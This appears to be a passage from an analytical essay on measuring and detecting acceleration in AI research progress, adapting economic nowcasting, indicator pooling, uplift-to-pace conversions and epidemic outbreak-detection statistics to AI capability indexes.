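The internal models seem to matter more for the shape of the change than for its size. Mowshowitz concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and the slope had not changed. The internal models make that hard to argue, because later scores kept climbing faster than the old trend. dprkay agrees that the internal models rule out a jump on its own, but finds that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. A slope multiple of 1.9 might therefore include some of the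 jump.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong user points out that Anthropic's change of pace in late 2025 is visible in the public ECI. Outsiders could therefore see signs of a change without the internal scores, even though the public data are sparse and noisy. The scores of internal models then helped to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single strong release.

### Keeping a usable record

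The first practical step is to archive every vintage, which for an AI index means saving the scores, the list of models and benchmarks, and the code on each publication date. The German project kept its nowcasts and the time-stamped hospital data in a public repository, so anyone can reconstruct what the teams knew on a given day.

The archive should also include official judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, concluded that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early November Anthropic had told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is based on such a doubling. The two statements do not contradict each other, but a record of only the later one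 would not show how quickly the company's view shifted.

Each model also needs several dates: when pretraining ended, when staff first used it, when the company released it and when each score appeared. The first day of internal use is the best date for studying the feedback loop, since that is when the model can start to speed up research. The choice of date can change the measured rate of progress. If a model scores 10 points higher than its predecessor, and staff began using the two models four months apart but the company released them six months apart, progress is 30 points a year by first use and 20 by release. On METR's graph, two internal models have the same dates as public ones, which dprkay takes to mean that each pair came from the same base model. Such shared dates are accurate enough for a rough trend but not for measuring delays.

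Companies could remove much of the problem by publishing the score of their best internal model on a fixed schedule, such as the first day of each quarter, without naming or describing the model. This would stop them from delaying a report because the score was high. OpenAI and Anthropic have published histories of their pretraining loss, although Kaplan notes that laboratories rarely share such data. A history released at once fills in many old rows of the triangle but doesn't provide an early warning. To avoid helping competitors, companies could send their scores to a trusted evaluator, which would publish only the speed multiple.

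Whoever publishes a speed multiple should also publish its revisions. The Ilmenau and Karlsruhe teams obtained their better intervals from the errors in their own past nowcasts, and the publishers of an AI index could do the same after a few years of records. If first estimates of the multiple typically moved by 0.3 within six months, a rise from 1.7 to 1.9 would be too small to justify an alarm.

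## Combining indicators into one estimate of the current pace

Even after correction for delay, indicators rarely agree. A capability index might suggest that the pace of progress has risen by half, while a staff survey suggests that it has tripled. Central banks deal with such disagreements every week. The first official figure for US gross domestic product (GDP) appears about a month after the quarter ends, but dozens of other series arrive in the meantime. In the third week of May, a forecaster might have a business survey for May, employment figures for April and trade figures for March. Economists call this unevenness in the latest available data the jagged edge.

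Forecasters used to feed a few key series into small equations and then adjust the result by judgement. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2008) showed how one model could take in about 200 series, from 35 releases a month, and update its estimate after each release.

### A few factors behind many series

Nobody can reliably estimate 200 separate effects on GDP from about 90 quarters of data. But most economic series rise and fall together, so a model can summarise them with a few common factors. The dynamic factor model has two equations:

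x_t = Λ f_t + e_t

f_t = A f_(t−1) + u_t

x_t contains the indicators for month t, and f_t contains the common factors, which nobody observes directly. The loadings in Λ set how strongly each indicator responds to each factor. e_t covers whatever affects one series alone, such as a strike that lowers car production but leaves house sales unchanged. In the second equation, A sets how much last month's factors carry over to this month, and u_t is the new shock. A final equation, GDP growth = α + βf, turns the factors into a nowcast.

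Giannone and colleagues used two factors and estimated the model in two steps. They first cut the data off at the last month for which every series was available and estimated the loadings and the carry-over from this complete block. Then they added back the later, incomplete months (the jagged edge) and estimated the factors up to the present with a Kalman filter, a method that updates an estimate each time a new measurement arrives.

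### What happens when a new figure arrives

Suppose a model has one factor, which it currently puts at 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5, so the variance P is 0.25. A business survey has a loading λ of 2, and the variance R of its own noise is 1. The filter first predicts the survey result, 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the survey comes in at 3.0, the surprise is 2.0. The filter multiplies this surprise by the gain,

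K = λP / (λ²P + R) = 0.5 / 2 = 0.25,

and adds the product to the old estimate, which gives 0.5 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.0. The standard error falls to about 0.35.

The gain is large when the model's estimate of the factor is uncertain and the survey is precise, and small when the estimate is precise and the survey is noisy. If a series has no figure yet, the model treats that series' noise as infinite. This sets its gain to zero, so the estimate depends on the other series and last month's state.

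If GDP growth is 2 + 1.2f, the survey raises the nowcast from 2.6% to 3.2%. This 0.6-point revision is the surprise of 2.0 multiplied by a weight of 0.3. When several releases arrive in a week, the forecaster can add up their contributions and see which one moved the nowcast most. For example, the New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for 24 May cut expected growth by 0.4 points to 1.4% and attributed most of the change to disappointing orders for durable goods. Because only the surprise counts, a good figure can lower the nowcast if it falls short of the model's forecast.

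The order in which data arrive also affects how much each series moves the estimate. In Giannone and colleagues' tests, a block of data containing the Philadelphia Fed's business survey moved the nowcast most, because the survey was the first to cover the current month. Industrial production is closer to what GDP measures, but it arrived later and added almost nothing. If two series carried identical information, as two AI capability indexes built on the same benchmarks would, only the first to appear would affect the estimate.

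The nowcast improved slowly as more data arrived. During the first month of a quarter, the model was less accurate than assuming constant growth, and it became more accurate only with the employment report in the second month. These tests used data as they stood in March 2005, so they left out most of the problems that revisions cause.

### Two nowcasts and their errors

The New York Fed publishes a dynamic factor nowcast every Friday. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses 35 series and five factors. One factor affects every series, and the others cover surveys, the labour market, prices and the disruption of 2020.

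The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow forecasts 13 components of GDP, such as consumer spending on services and investment in housing, and adds them up much as the official statisticians do. Most of the forecasts use bridge equations, which relate a monthly series to the component it feeds into. For one category of business buildings, growth in monthly construction spending has a correlation of 0.97 with growth in the official component, according to Higgins (2025), in *Forecasting Challenges in Turbulent Times*. GDPNow uses a dynamic factor only to fill in monthly figures that are not yet available.

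The table compares each model's last nowcast before the first official estimate with that estimate, using root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight.

| Model | Quarters | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| New York Fed | Mid-2006 to end of 2019 | 1.1 |
| New York Fed | End of 2020 to early 2023 | 2.8 |
| GDPNow | Mid-2011 to mid-2025 | 1.2 |

The table cannot show which model is better, because the New York figures come from running the 2023 model on old data vintages and the periods differ. American growth is usually 2% or 3% a year, so even an error of 1.1 percentage points is large. The Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* page gives the model's average absolute error as 0.77 points and says this is not compelling evidence that the model beats professional forecasters.

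### The gold imports of 2025

In early 2025, investors rushed gold into the United States before new tariffs could apply to it. Imports of gold bars rose from $2.1 billion in November 2024 to $28.7 billion in January (Higgins, 2025, *The Switch*). On 28 February, the Atlanta Fed's GDPNow estimate of first-quarter growth fell from 2.3% to −1.5%. Trade accounted for most of the fall. The contribution of net exports went from −0.41 to −3.70 percentage points, according to Atlanta Fed figures quoted in *A Comment on GDPNow* (Calculated Risk, 2025).

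Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because other countries produced them. Normally the same goods are also counted as spending or inventory, which cancels the subtraction. But the gold had mostly moved from foreign vaults to American ones without being consumed, so nothing cancelled the subtraction. The early trade report grouped gold bars with industrial supplies, so the model could not separate out the gold until the full report came out on 6 March.

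The Atlanta Fed then published both its standard model, which included gold, and an adjusted version without it (Pendered, 2025, *GDPNow*). By 24 April the standard version showed a contraction of 2.5% and the adjusted one a contraction of 0.4% (investingLive, 2025). The first official estimate was a slight contraction. The standard model's final error was its largest since 2020, and even the adjusted version missed noticeably.

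The import figures were correct, but the usual link between imports and GDP failed. An AI index could fail in the same way if, for example, a company began to log routine software tests as agent research hours. The measured hours would jump without any change in research. The fault in GDPNow was easy to find because the model's breakdown by component showed that most of the fall came from net exports. Publishing both the original and corrected versions then let readers see how much the correction mattered. An AI index should also break its estimate down by component and publish both versions when it is corrected.

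### Pooling three estimates of the speed multiple

Suppose analysts have three estimates of the speed multiple at an AI company (the numbers here are invented). A public capability index gives 1.4 with a standard error of 0.4, the company's internal index gives 1.9 with a standard error of 0.3, and a staff survey, converted into an overall pace, gives 2.5 with a standard error of 1.0.

If the errors are independent, the best weight for each estimate is proportional to 1/(standard error)². The weights are 6.25, 11.1 and 1, or 34%, 61% and 5% of the total. The combined estimate is then

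(6.25 × 1.4 + 11.1 × 1.9 + 1 × 2.5) / 18.4 ≈ 1.76,

and its standard error is 1/√18.4 ≈ 0.23, smaller than that of any single indicator.

The two indexes probably share some of their errors, however. If both contain many coding benchmarks and the company has trained its latest models especially hard on code, both will overstate general progress. Let the correlation ρ between their errors be 0.7. For two estimates with standard errors s₁ and s₂, the best weights are proportional to

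s₂² − ρs₁s₂ for the first and s₁² − ρs₁s₂ for the second.

That gives 0.09 − 0.084 = 0.006 for the public index and 0.16 − 0.084 = 0.076 for the internal one. The public index gets only 7% of the weight because it shares most of the internal index's errors and has others of its own. Together the two indexes give 1.86 with an error of 0.30, which is no more precise than the internal index alone. Adding the survey brings the estimate to about 1.92, with an error of 0.29.

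The error margin matters more here than the weights. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would report 1.76 with an error of 0.23, but the true error of that estimate would be about 0.30. The analyst's weights would barely reduce the estimate's accuracy, but an alarm based on the understated error would go off too often.

Errors in AI indicators are likely to be correlated. The public index and the time horizon both draw heavily on code, and Todd notes that time horizons track Anthropic's internal index quite closely. One of Todd's readers also pointed out that the outside estimate placing Mythos on the public trend was converted from Anthropic's scores, so counting it alongside Anthropic's own index would have meant counting the same dataset twice.

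An indicator from a different kind of source improves the estimate more than another benchmark index of similar quality would. For example, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR have looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Such records would arrive later than internal scores, but few of their errors would come from the choice of benchmarks.

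### From researcher uplift to overall pace

Pooling indicators only works if they all estimate the same quantity. A survey that finds a researcher uplift of 4 does not imply a speed multiple of 4, because research also needs compute for experiments. In *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, Forethought asked AI researchers what would hold back progress if AI supplied abundant labour. Most named the time that experiments take to run.

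Ryan Greenblatt sets out a conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It has two steps:

algorithmic pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

overall pace = 2/3 × algorithmic pace + 1/3

L is the researcher uplift and C is research compute, relative to what the company would otherwise have had. The first equation is a Cobb-Douglas function, the same one Tadepalli used to study Anthropic's compute. The second reflects Greenblatt's view that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, which AI assistance does not speed up.

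With compute unchanged, an uplift of 4 makes algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast and raises the overall pace by a factor of about 1.75. For an uplift of 1.6, the factors are about 1.3 and 1.2. The latter is close to Greenblatt's earlier estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, where a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raised the overall pace by a factor of 1.15 to 1.2. That estimate includes an extra reduction because engineering is only part of researchers' work.

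An uplift of 4 here means that AI helps the company as much as if everyone did four hours' work in every hour, including thinking and meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate. Uplift in this sense also differs from "speed" in METR's survey, which is the time saved on a fixed set of tasks.

In these equations, doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of 5.3 if compute is unchanged, but only 3 if the company has twice the research compute it would otherwise have had. An analyst who left out compute would therefore attribute gains from the extra chips to AI assistance.

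### Cotra's chain and Kwa's code estimate

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled to infer the uplift from AI assistance. If AI assistance caused the doubling and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before. The factor is 2.5 if algorithms account for two thirds of progress and 3 if they account for half. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Assuming that labour and experiment compute matter equally, the algorithmic pace is the square root of the uplift, so the uplift is between 2² = 4 and 3² = 9.

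Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so an uplift that doubles the pace at first will not keep it doubled. Cotra thinks that after several months of rapid progress, the uplift needed to sustain the doubled pace might be about 10. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. These reports are weak evidence, because programmers judged their own speed badly in METR's 2025 trial.

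Cotra and Greenblatt use nearly the same equation, although their figures of 10 and 1.6 are far apart. Putting Cotra's uplift of 10 into Greenblatt's version gives an overall pace of 2.7, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They differ mainly in the evidence they start from. Greenblatt judged how much earlier models helped engineers, whereas Cotra worked out how much help researchers would need to explain a later doubling. Cotra's uplift is therefore not separate evidence for the doubling, and converting it back into a pace and pooling it with the capability index would count the index twice.

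Kwa, the first author of METR's time-horizon paper, starts from the eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and nothing else they do has sped up, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. But code may be a poor substitute for the rest of research, so Kwa also varies the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one activity can make up for less of another.

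| Elasticity | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 3 (good substitutes) | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because all three cases have to produce the same eightfold rise in code. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to that work, so coding must have become extremely fast for output to rise that much. The uplift is more sensitive to the share of time researchers used to spend coding. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

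The estimate also depends on how useful the extra code is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, Kwa's estimate drops to about 2, and it drops further if much of the code is barely useful. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which would raise the algorithmic pace by a factor of about 1.7 and the overall pace by a factor of about 1.4.

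### Which assumptions matter most

The table shows how much uplift a doubling would require under different assumptions. It holds research compute constant and does not account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Estimate | Exponent on labour | What doubles | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 0.55 | Algorithmic pace | 3.5 |
| Greenblatt, central | 0.55 | Overall pace | 5.3 |
| Greenblatt, labour matters more | 0.7 | Overall pace | 3.7 |
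| Greenblatt, labour matters less | 0.3 | Overall pace | 21 |
| Cotra | 0.5 | Overall pace | 4 to 9 |

Kwa and Greenblatt use the same exponent. Kwa's figure is lower only because it excludes the third of progress that comes from larger training runs. The exponent matters far more, because Greenblatt considers both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible and the required uplift differs almost sixfold between them. Anthropic's estimate of the required uplift was higher still. When its staff reported an uplift of 4 from Mythos, the company said that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25 in Greenblatt's equations. Redwood Research objects that Anthropic relied on this estimate without publishing the model behind it.

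A constant exponent may also be the wrong assumption. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a more general function, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute can vary:

algorithmic pace = (0.55 × L^ρ + 0.45 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weights here are Greenblatt's exponents, and σ is the elasticity (this ρ is unrelated to the correlation above). If σ is 0.5 and compute does not change, the algorithmic pace cannot exceed 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2, so the overall pace cannot exceed about 1.8, however much AI labour is added. For an uplift of 1.6, this function gives an overall pace of 1.17, almost the same as the Cobb-Douglas 1.20. The choice of function therefore made little difference to Greenblatt's early estimate, but it could determine whether AI assistance alone can explain a doubling.

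A survey-based speed multiple needs a wide margin of error. If the true uplift is between 1.6 and 4 and the exponent is between 0.3 and 0.7, the Cobb-Douglas version gives an overall pace from 1.1 to 2.1.

### Why a factor model would be fragile for AI

There is too little data to combine AI indicators with a dynamic factor model. The method's accuracy depends on having many series over a long period. Giannone and colleagues had about 200 series from 1982 onwards, and the New York Fed's data start in 1985. Most AI indicators are a few years old at best, and their definitions keep changing. A model with ten indicators and one factor has 31 unknowns: a mean, a loading and a noise variance for each indicator, plus the factor's carry-over from one quarter to the next. Three years of quarterly figures would provide at most 120 numbers to estimate them.

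When a factor model combines 200 economic series, errors that affect only a few of them mostly average out. If four out of ten AI indicators share the same coding benchmarks, the model could treat progress on those benchmarks as the common factor. Economists can also check their factor against decades of official GDP figures, but nobody publishes a complete record of the best internal AI models.

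A model trained on long records can still fail in new conditions. Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what their nowcasting model would have shown in spring 2020. Adding April's job losses pushed the nowcast of second-quarter growth down to an annual rate of −143%, even though an economy cannot shrink by more than 100%. By the end of the quarter, the nowcast had recovered to about −36.5%, with a 68% interval 2.8 points wide. The first official figure was −32.9%, well outside that interval. An AI acceleration would also be a new condition, and a model built to detect it would have far less training data.

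The formula for correlated errors has a milder version of this weakness, because analysts would have to guess the correlation. If the errors of the two indexes in the invented example had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the best weight on the public index would be negative, and the combined estimate would rise from 1.92 to 2.19. Analysts using the formula would be treating the public index's low reading as a sign that the internal one was also too low. This inference is valid if the correlation is 0.9, but a few years of data cannot establish that it is.

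A cruder but safer method is to average the indicators that share a source, then combine the resulting groups. The two indexes average 1.65, and adding the survey gives 1.73 with an error of 0.31. If the correlation is 0.9, the estimate rises only to 1.74. The error is slightly larger than with the ideal formula, but the estimate barely depends on the correlation, which nobody knows.

The St. Louis Fed's nowcast is another simple design. As Pendered explains, it starts each quarter from the consensus of professional forecasters and moves up or down as data come in stronger or weaker than expected. An AI version could start from a panel's median speed multiple, say 1.8, and the panel's forecast of the next frontier model's score, say 166. If the publishers had fixed a weight of 0.05 per point in advance and the model scored 169, three points above the forecast, the estimate would rise by 0.15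 to 1.95, and anyone could trace the revision to that one result.

Whichever method they choose, the publishers should also show the estimate with each indicator left out in turn. In the example with a correlation of 0.7, dropping the public index raises the combined figure from 1.92 to 1.95, while dropping the internal index lowers it to 1.55. So about 40% of the apparent acceleration would depend on scores that only the company can check.

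## Testing whether the growth rate has changed

A combined speed multiple of 1.9 could reflect a lasting change of pace or just a few strong releases. To find out which, analysts need a test they can repeat as new data arrive. Public health agencies run such tests routinely because they track too many diseases for anyone to study each graph by eye.

### Outbreak thresholds

*Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes two families of outbreak detector. One compares the latest count with a threshold, and the other adds up evidence over several weeks.

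The best-known threshold comes from the Farrington method, which the statistician Paddy Farrington and colleagues published in 1996 for infections in England and Wales. It predicts this week's count from the same few weeks in earlier years, allowing for any long-term trend. Past outbreaks get less weight in the prediction, because otherwise a large epidemic last year would hide a new one this year. The formula is

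threshold = μ × (1 + (2/3) × z × s/μ)^(3/2),

where μ is the expected count and s is the standard error of the prediction. The value of z sets how strict the test is. The power of 3/2 corrects for the lopsided spread of small counts, which can't fall below zero but can rise a long way.

If μ is 10, s is 3.3 and z is 1.96, the threshold is 17.1, so 18 or more cases raise the alarm. In a normal week the chance of that should be about 2.5%, or one false alarm every 40 weeks.

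A threshold works well for large, sudden outbreaks, but it uses only the latest count. If the weekly average rises from 10 cases to 15, only about one week in four will reach a threshold of 18. On an AI index, the same test could also give false alarms, because one unusually strong model could trigger it without any change in pace.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the evidence. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for quality control in factories. After each new observation, the total becomes

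S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new observation is if a change has happened than if nothing has changed. Its logarithm is positive when the observation is more probable under a change and negative when it is less probable. The test adds up these logarithms but never lets the total drop below zero, because otherwise a long quiet period would build up a deficit that a real outbreak would first have to cancel.

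If a disease averages 10 cases a week normally and 15 in an outbreak, and cases occur independently, the log-likelihood ratio for a week with x cases is x ln(1.5) − 5. The counts in the following example are invented.

| Week | Cases | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1.35 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | +0.68 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 13 | +0.27 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 16 | +1.49 | 2.44 |
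| 6 | 15 | +1.08 | 3.52 |
| 7 | 16 | +1.49 | 5.00 |

With an alarm level of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the CUSUM raises the alarm in week 7, although no week comes near the Farrington threshold of 18 cases.

The alarm level controls both the false alarm rate and the detection delay. If the level is ln A, false alarms come at least A observations apart on average, so a level of ln 100, or about 4.6, means an average of at least 100 weeks between them. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (2015) proves the same rule for a procedure that searches many data series at once for a change of slope. Once an outbreak has started, the total in this example grows by about 1.08 a week, so it reaches 4.6 after about four weeks. Raising A from 100 to 10,000 doubles the alarm level to 9.2 and the delay to between eight and nine weeks. Making false alarms much rarer therefore adds only a few weeks of delay, provided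 the analyst has the right baseline and noise level.

The analyst also has to choose the size of change to look for. If the average rises only to 12 cases, the weekly increment of a CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 15 will average −0.13, so it may miss the rise for a very long time.

### Why a steeper slope is slow to show

In the disease example, each week of the outbreak brings about as much evidence as the last. A steeper slope on a capability index is harder to detect because at first the scores are barely above the old trend.

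Suppose the slope rises by Δ points a year. A model that comes out t years later will score Δt points above the old trend on average. If individual scores scatter around the trend with standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood ratio from that model will average (Δt)²/(2σ²). With n releases a year, the total after T years is about

n × ∫₀ᵀ (Δt)²/(2σ²) dt = nΔ²T³/(6σ²).

Setting this equal to ln A and solving for T gives the detection delay in years:

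T = (6σ² ln A / (nΔ²))^(1/3).

If the slope doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, with σ = 3, six releases a year and A = 100, the delay is (248.7/1,350)^(1/3) ≈ 0.57 years, or about seven months. In that time, AI makes as much progress as it would have made in almost fourteen months at the old pace. The table shows how the evidence builds up with a release every two months.

| Months since the change | Average points above the old trend | Total log-likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio |
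|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.74 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 4.86 | 129 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 10.42 | about 33,000 |

On average, the first release provides almost no evidence, and the third provides enough to settle the question. The alarm comes at six months here rather than seven because the formula treats releases as a continuous stream. Actual results vary widely by chance. When the expected likelihood ratio is 100, the actual one could easily be anywhere from 5 to 2,000, so a real doubling will often take longer to detect.

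Because of the cube root, tripling the number of releases cuts the delay by only about 31%. Halving the noise cuts it by 37%, as much as quadrupling the number of releases would. Adding better benchmarks to an index may therefore shorten the delay more than testing every minor model.

A test designed to detect a doubling could also miss a smaller acceleration. If the slope rises from 15 points a year to less than 22.5 (a speed multiple below 1.5), the evidence for a doubling will be negative on average.

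Passing this test doesn't rule out a one-off jump. A jump of the right size fits the first few months after a change of slope fairly well, so only a quarter of the evidence distinguishes the two. Detecting a change of slope and ruling out a jump therefore takes 4^(1/3), or 1.59, times as long, which is eleven months instead of seven.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds a cube-root law for a different kind of data, the waiting times between successive research ideas. It assumes favorable conditions, in which the observer knows the baseline rate and the starting date and makes a single decision at the end. The paper warns against applying its error bounds to a test repeated after every idea, which needs its own limit on false alarms.

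Slope tests can be much faster when data are plentiful. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) applied one to daily Covid-19 counts, with a 5% chance of a false alarm within a year. In an early outbreak, the test detected a rise on 26 February and dated the change to about five days earlier. It took two to three weeks to detect a later wave that began at the end of June. Epidemics are easier to test because they are counted daily and grow explosively. AI provides fewer data points, since developers release a record-setting model only every few months.

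### When the old trend is uncertain

The calculation so far assumes that analysts know the old slope exactly. In practice they have to estimate it from earlier scores, and an error in the old trend can hide a change or imitate one. If they have L years of data from before the change, with the same number of releases a year, the delay becomes

T = T₀ / (1 − T₀/L),

where T₀ is the delay with a known baseline. In the example, T₀ is about seven months. Four years of earlier data bring the delay to eight months, two years to nine and a half, and one year to sixteen. If L is shorter than T₀, the test never reaches the required likelihood ratio, however long analysts wait. They can't tell a new slope from an old one that they hardly observed.

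Short baselines are a serious problem for AI, because a second acceleration may come soon after the first. METR places a change of pace at Anthropic in October 2025, about eighteen months after the April 2024 change in the public index. With an eighteen-month baseline, the delay in the example is eleven months. Analysts could use older data too, but would then have to estimate both changes together.

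### Why resurgence is harder to detect than decline

Epidemiologists have studied a similar limit for the reproduction number R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In *Fundamental limits on inferring epidemic resurgence in real time*, Parag and Donnelly (2022) asked how quickly a health agency could notice R crossing 1 in either direction. They simulated 1,000 epidemics for each of five diseases and assumed that every case was reported at once. They compared the estimates available on each day with estimates that also used all the later data.

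Rises in the reproduction number above 1 took at least 5 to 10 times as long to detect as falls below 1. The delay in detecting a rise was about as long as the disease's generation time, the usual time between a person becoming infected and infecting someone else. Delays in testing and reporting would add to this delay.

The difference comes from the number of cases at the time. If λ is the number of recent cases, weighted by how infectious they are now, the smallest possible standard error for R is about √(R/λ). Suppose R rises from 0.9 to 1.2. If λ is 25, the standard error is 0.22 and the rise is hard to distinguish from chance. If λ is 400, the standard error is 0.055 and the rise is obvious. Governments usually impose controls when cases are high, so they can see the effect quickly, but a resurgence usually starts when cases are low and so takes longer to detect.

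Record-setting AI models are scarce, which makes a change in growth rate hard to detect, as low case numbers do in an epidemic. But an acceleration may be easier to detect than a slowdown, the reverse of the pattern in epidemics, because an acceleration should produce more record-setting models and a slowdown fewer. Analysts would still face a long delay in detecting it.

Averaging R across groups can also hide a resurgence. Suppose 10% of current infections are in a group where R is 1.5, and R is 0.9 everywhere else. The overall R is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the epidemic seems to be shrinking while one part of it is growing fast. A follow-up, *Risk averse reproduction numbers improve resurgence detection*, tests an alternative statistic on six Covid-19 datasets in which resurgences began locally and then spread.

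An industry-wide average could hide an acceleration at a single AI company in the same way. A series that tracks only the best public model could hide it too, because a company in second place can speed up for months before it takes the lead. Analysts should therefore run the test on each major developer as well as on the whole frontier, though the test will take longer to detect a change at a single developer because there are fewer releases to analyze.

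Parag and Donnelly conclude that better and more varied data would help more than better statistical models of routine case counts. Their simulations assumed perfect reporting and used close to the best possible methods, but the delay remained.

### How late economists noticed the productivity boom

In the 1990s, economists had to recognise a change in the growth rate of American labour productivity, the output from each hour of work. In hindsight, growth clearly rose from about 1.5% a year, its rate since 1973, to about 3%, its rate before 1973. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the long-run growth estimates that forecasters published at the start of each year.

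| Source of estimate (% a year) | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Most of the adjustment came in 2000, about four years after the boom began. Forecasters had been just as slow in the 1970s. The Council of Economic Advisers estimated long-run growth at 2.8% in 1970 and did not lower the estimate to 1.5% until 1979, although the slowdown began around 1973. Many economists think this delay contributed to the decade's inflation, because policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow and kept interest rates too low.

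Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduced the forecasters' behaviour well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest annual growth − old estimate).

If growth rose permanently from 1.3% to 2.9%, this rule's estimate would reach only about 1.8% after three years. The low weight on new data is reasonable because productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a higher weight would lead forecasters to mistake noise for a change in the trend.

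Quarterly productivity growth is noisier still, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points at an annual rate (Kahn and Rich 2003, *Tracking the New Economy*). If each quarter's noise were independent, a rise in average growth from 1.3% to 2.9% would take about 14 years to produce a likelihood ratio of 100. Kahn and Rich found that productivity data alone could not establish the change, so they added consumption and workers' pay, both per hour worked, because economic theory implies that these should share productivity's long-run trend.

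Kahn and Rich's model assumes that the economy switches between a high-growth and a low-growth state, and it estimates the probability of each. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (November 2006), they ran the model on the data available at earlier dates to see what it would have shown then. Looking back from 2006, they dated the switch to high growth to about 1997. The August 1998 data showed a distinct rise in the probability of high growth, and by August 1999 the result was almost as clear as in hindsight. The model would therefore have given a first sign within a year and a firm one within two, well before economists agreed. Share prices were too volatile to serve as an early indicator.

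The same model's later results show how hard it is to label an alarm as false. In mid-2005, its estimates began to signal a return to slow growth. Statisticians then revised pay growth upwards, the signal faded, and in the 2006 article Kahn and Rich called it a brief "false alarm". But with further revisions in mid-2007, the model indicated that slow growth had returned in 2004. The signal wavered again after 2009, and revisions in August 2011 raised the probability of slow growth from about 0.4 to 0.9 (Kahn and Rich, *The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed*, 2011). *The Highs and Lows of Productivity Growth* (Matthes and Seitelman, 2020) also estimates that the low-growth period began in 2004, so the 2005 warning was probably right.

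AI capability scores are far less noisy than productivity figures relative to the changes that analysts want to detect, so a decade-long delay in detecting one is unlikely. Kahn and Rich's use of pay and consumption data is still a good approach for AI, because several series that share a trend for a known reason can help analysts settle a question that they couldn't settle with one. Their experience also suggests that analysts should wait for several rounds of data revisions before classifying an alarm as false.

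### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

Epoch AI's April 2026 study is the most thorough test of whether public AI capabilities have sped up. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight curves of score (y) against time (t) to each measure.

| Curve | Formula or method | What it describes |
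|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | A steady pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new slope, or both |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or one with a single break | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A slow, continuing acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A continuing acceleration set by p |
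| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit by a fixed date |

A more flexible curve will usually fit past data better, even if the extra flexibility captures only noise. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted scores not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured the curve's prediction error on later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead. In this method, called expanding-window validation, each prediction uses only earlier data, as a real forecast would.

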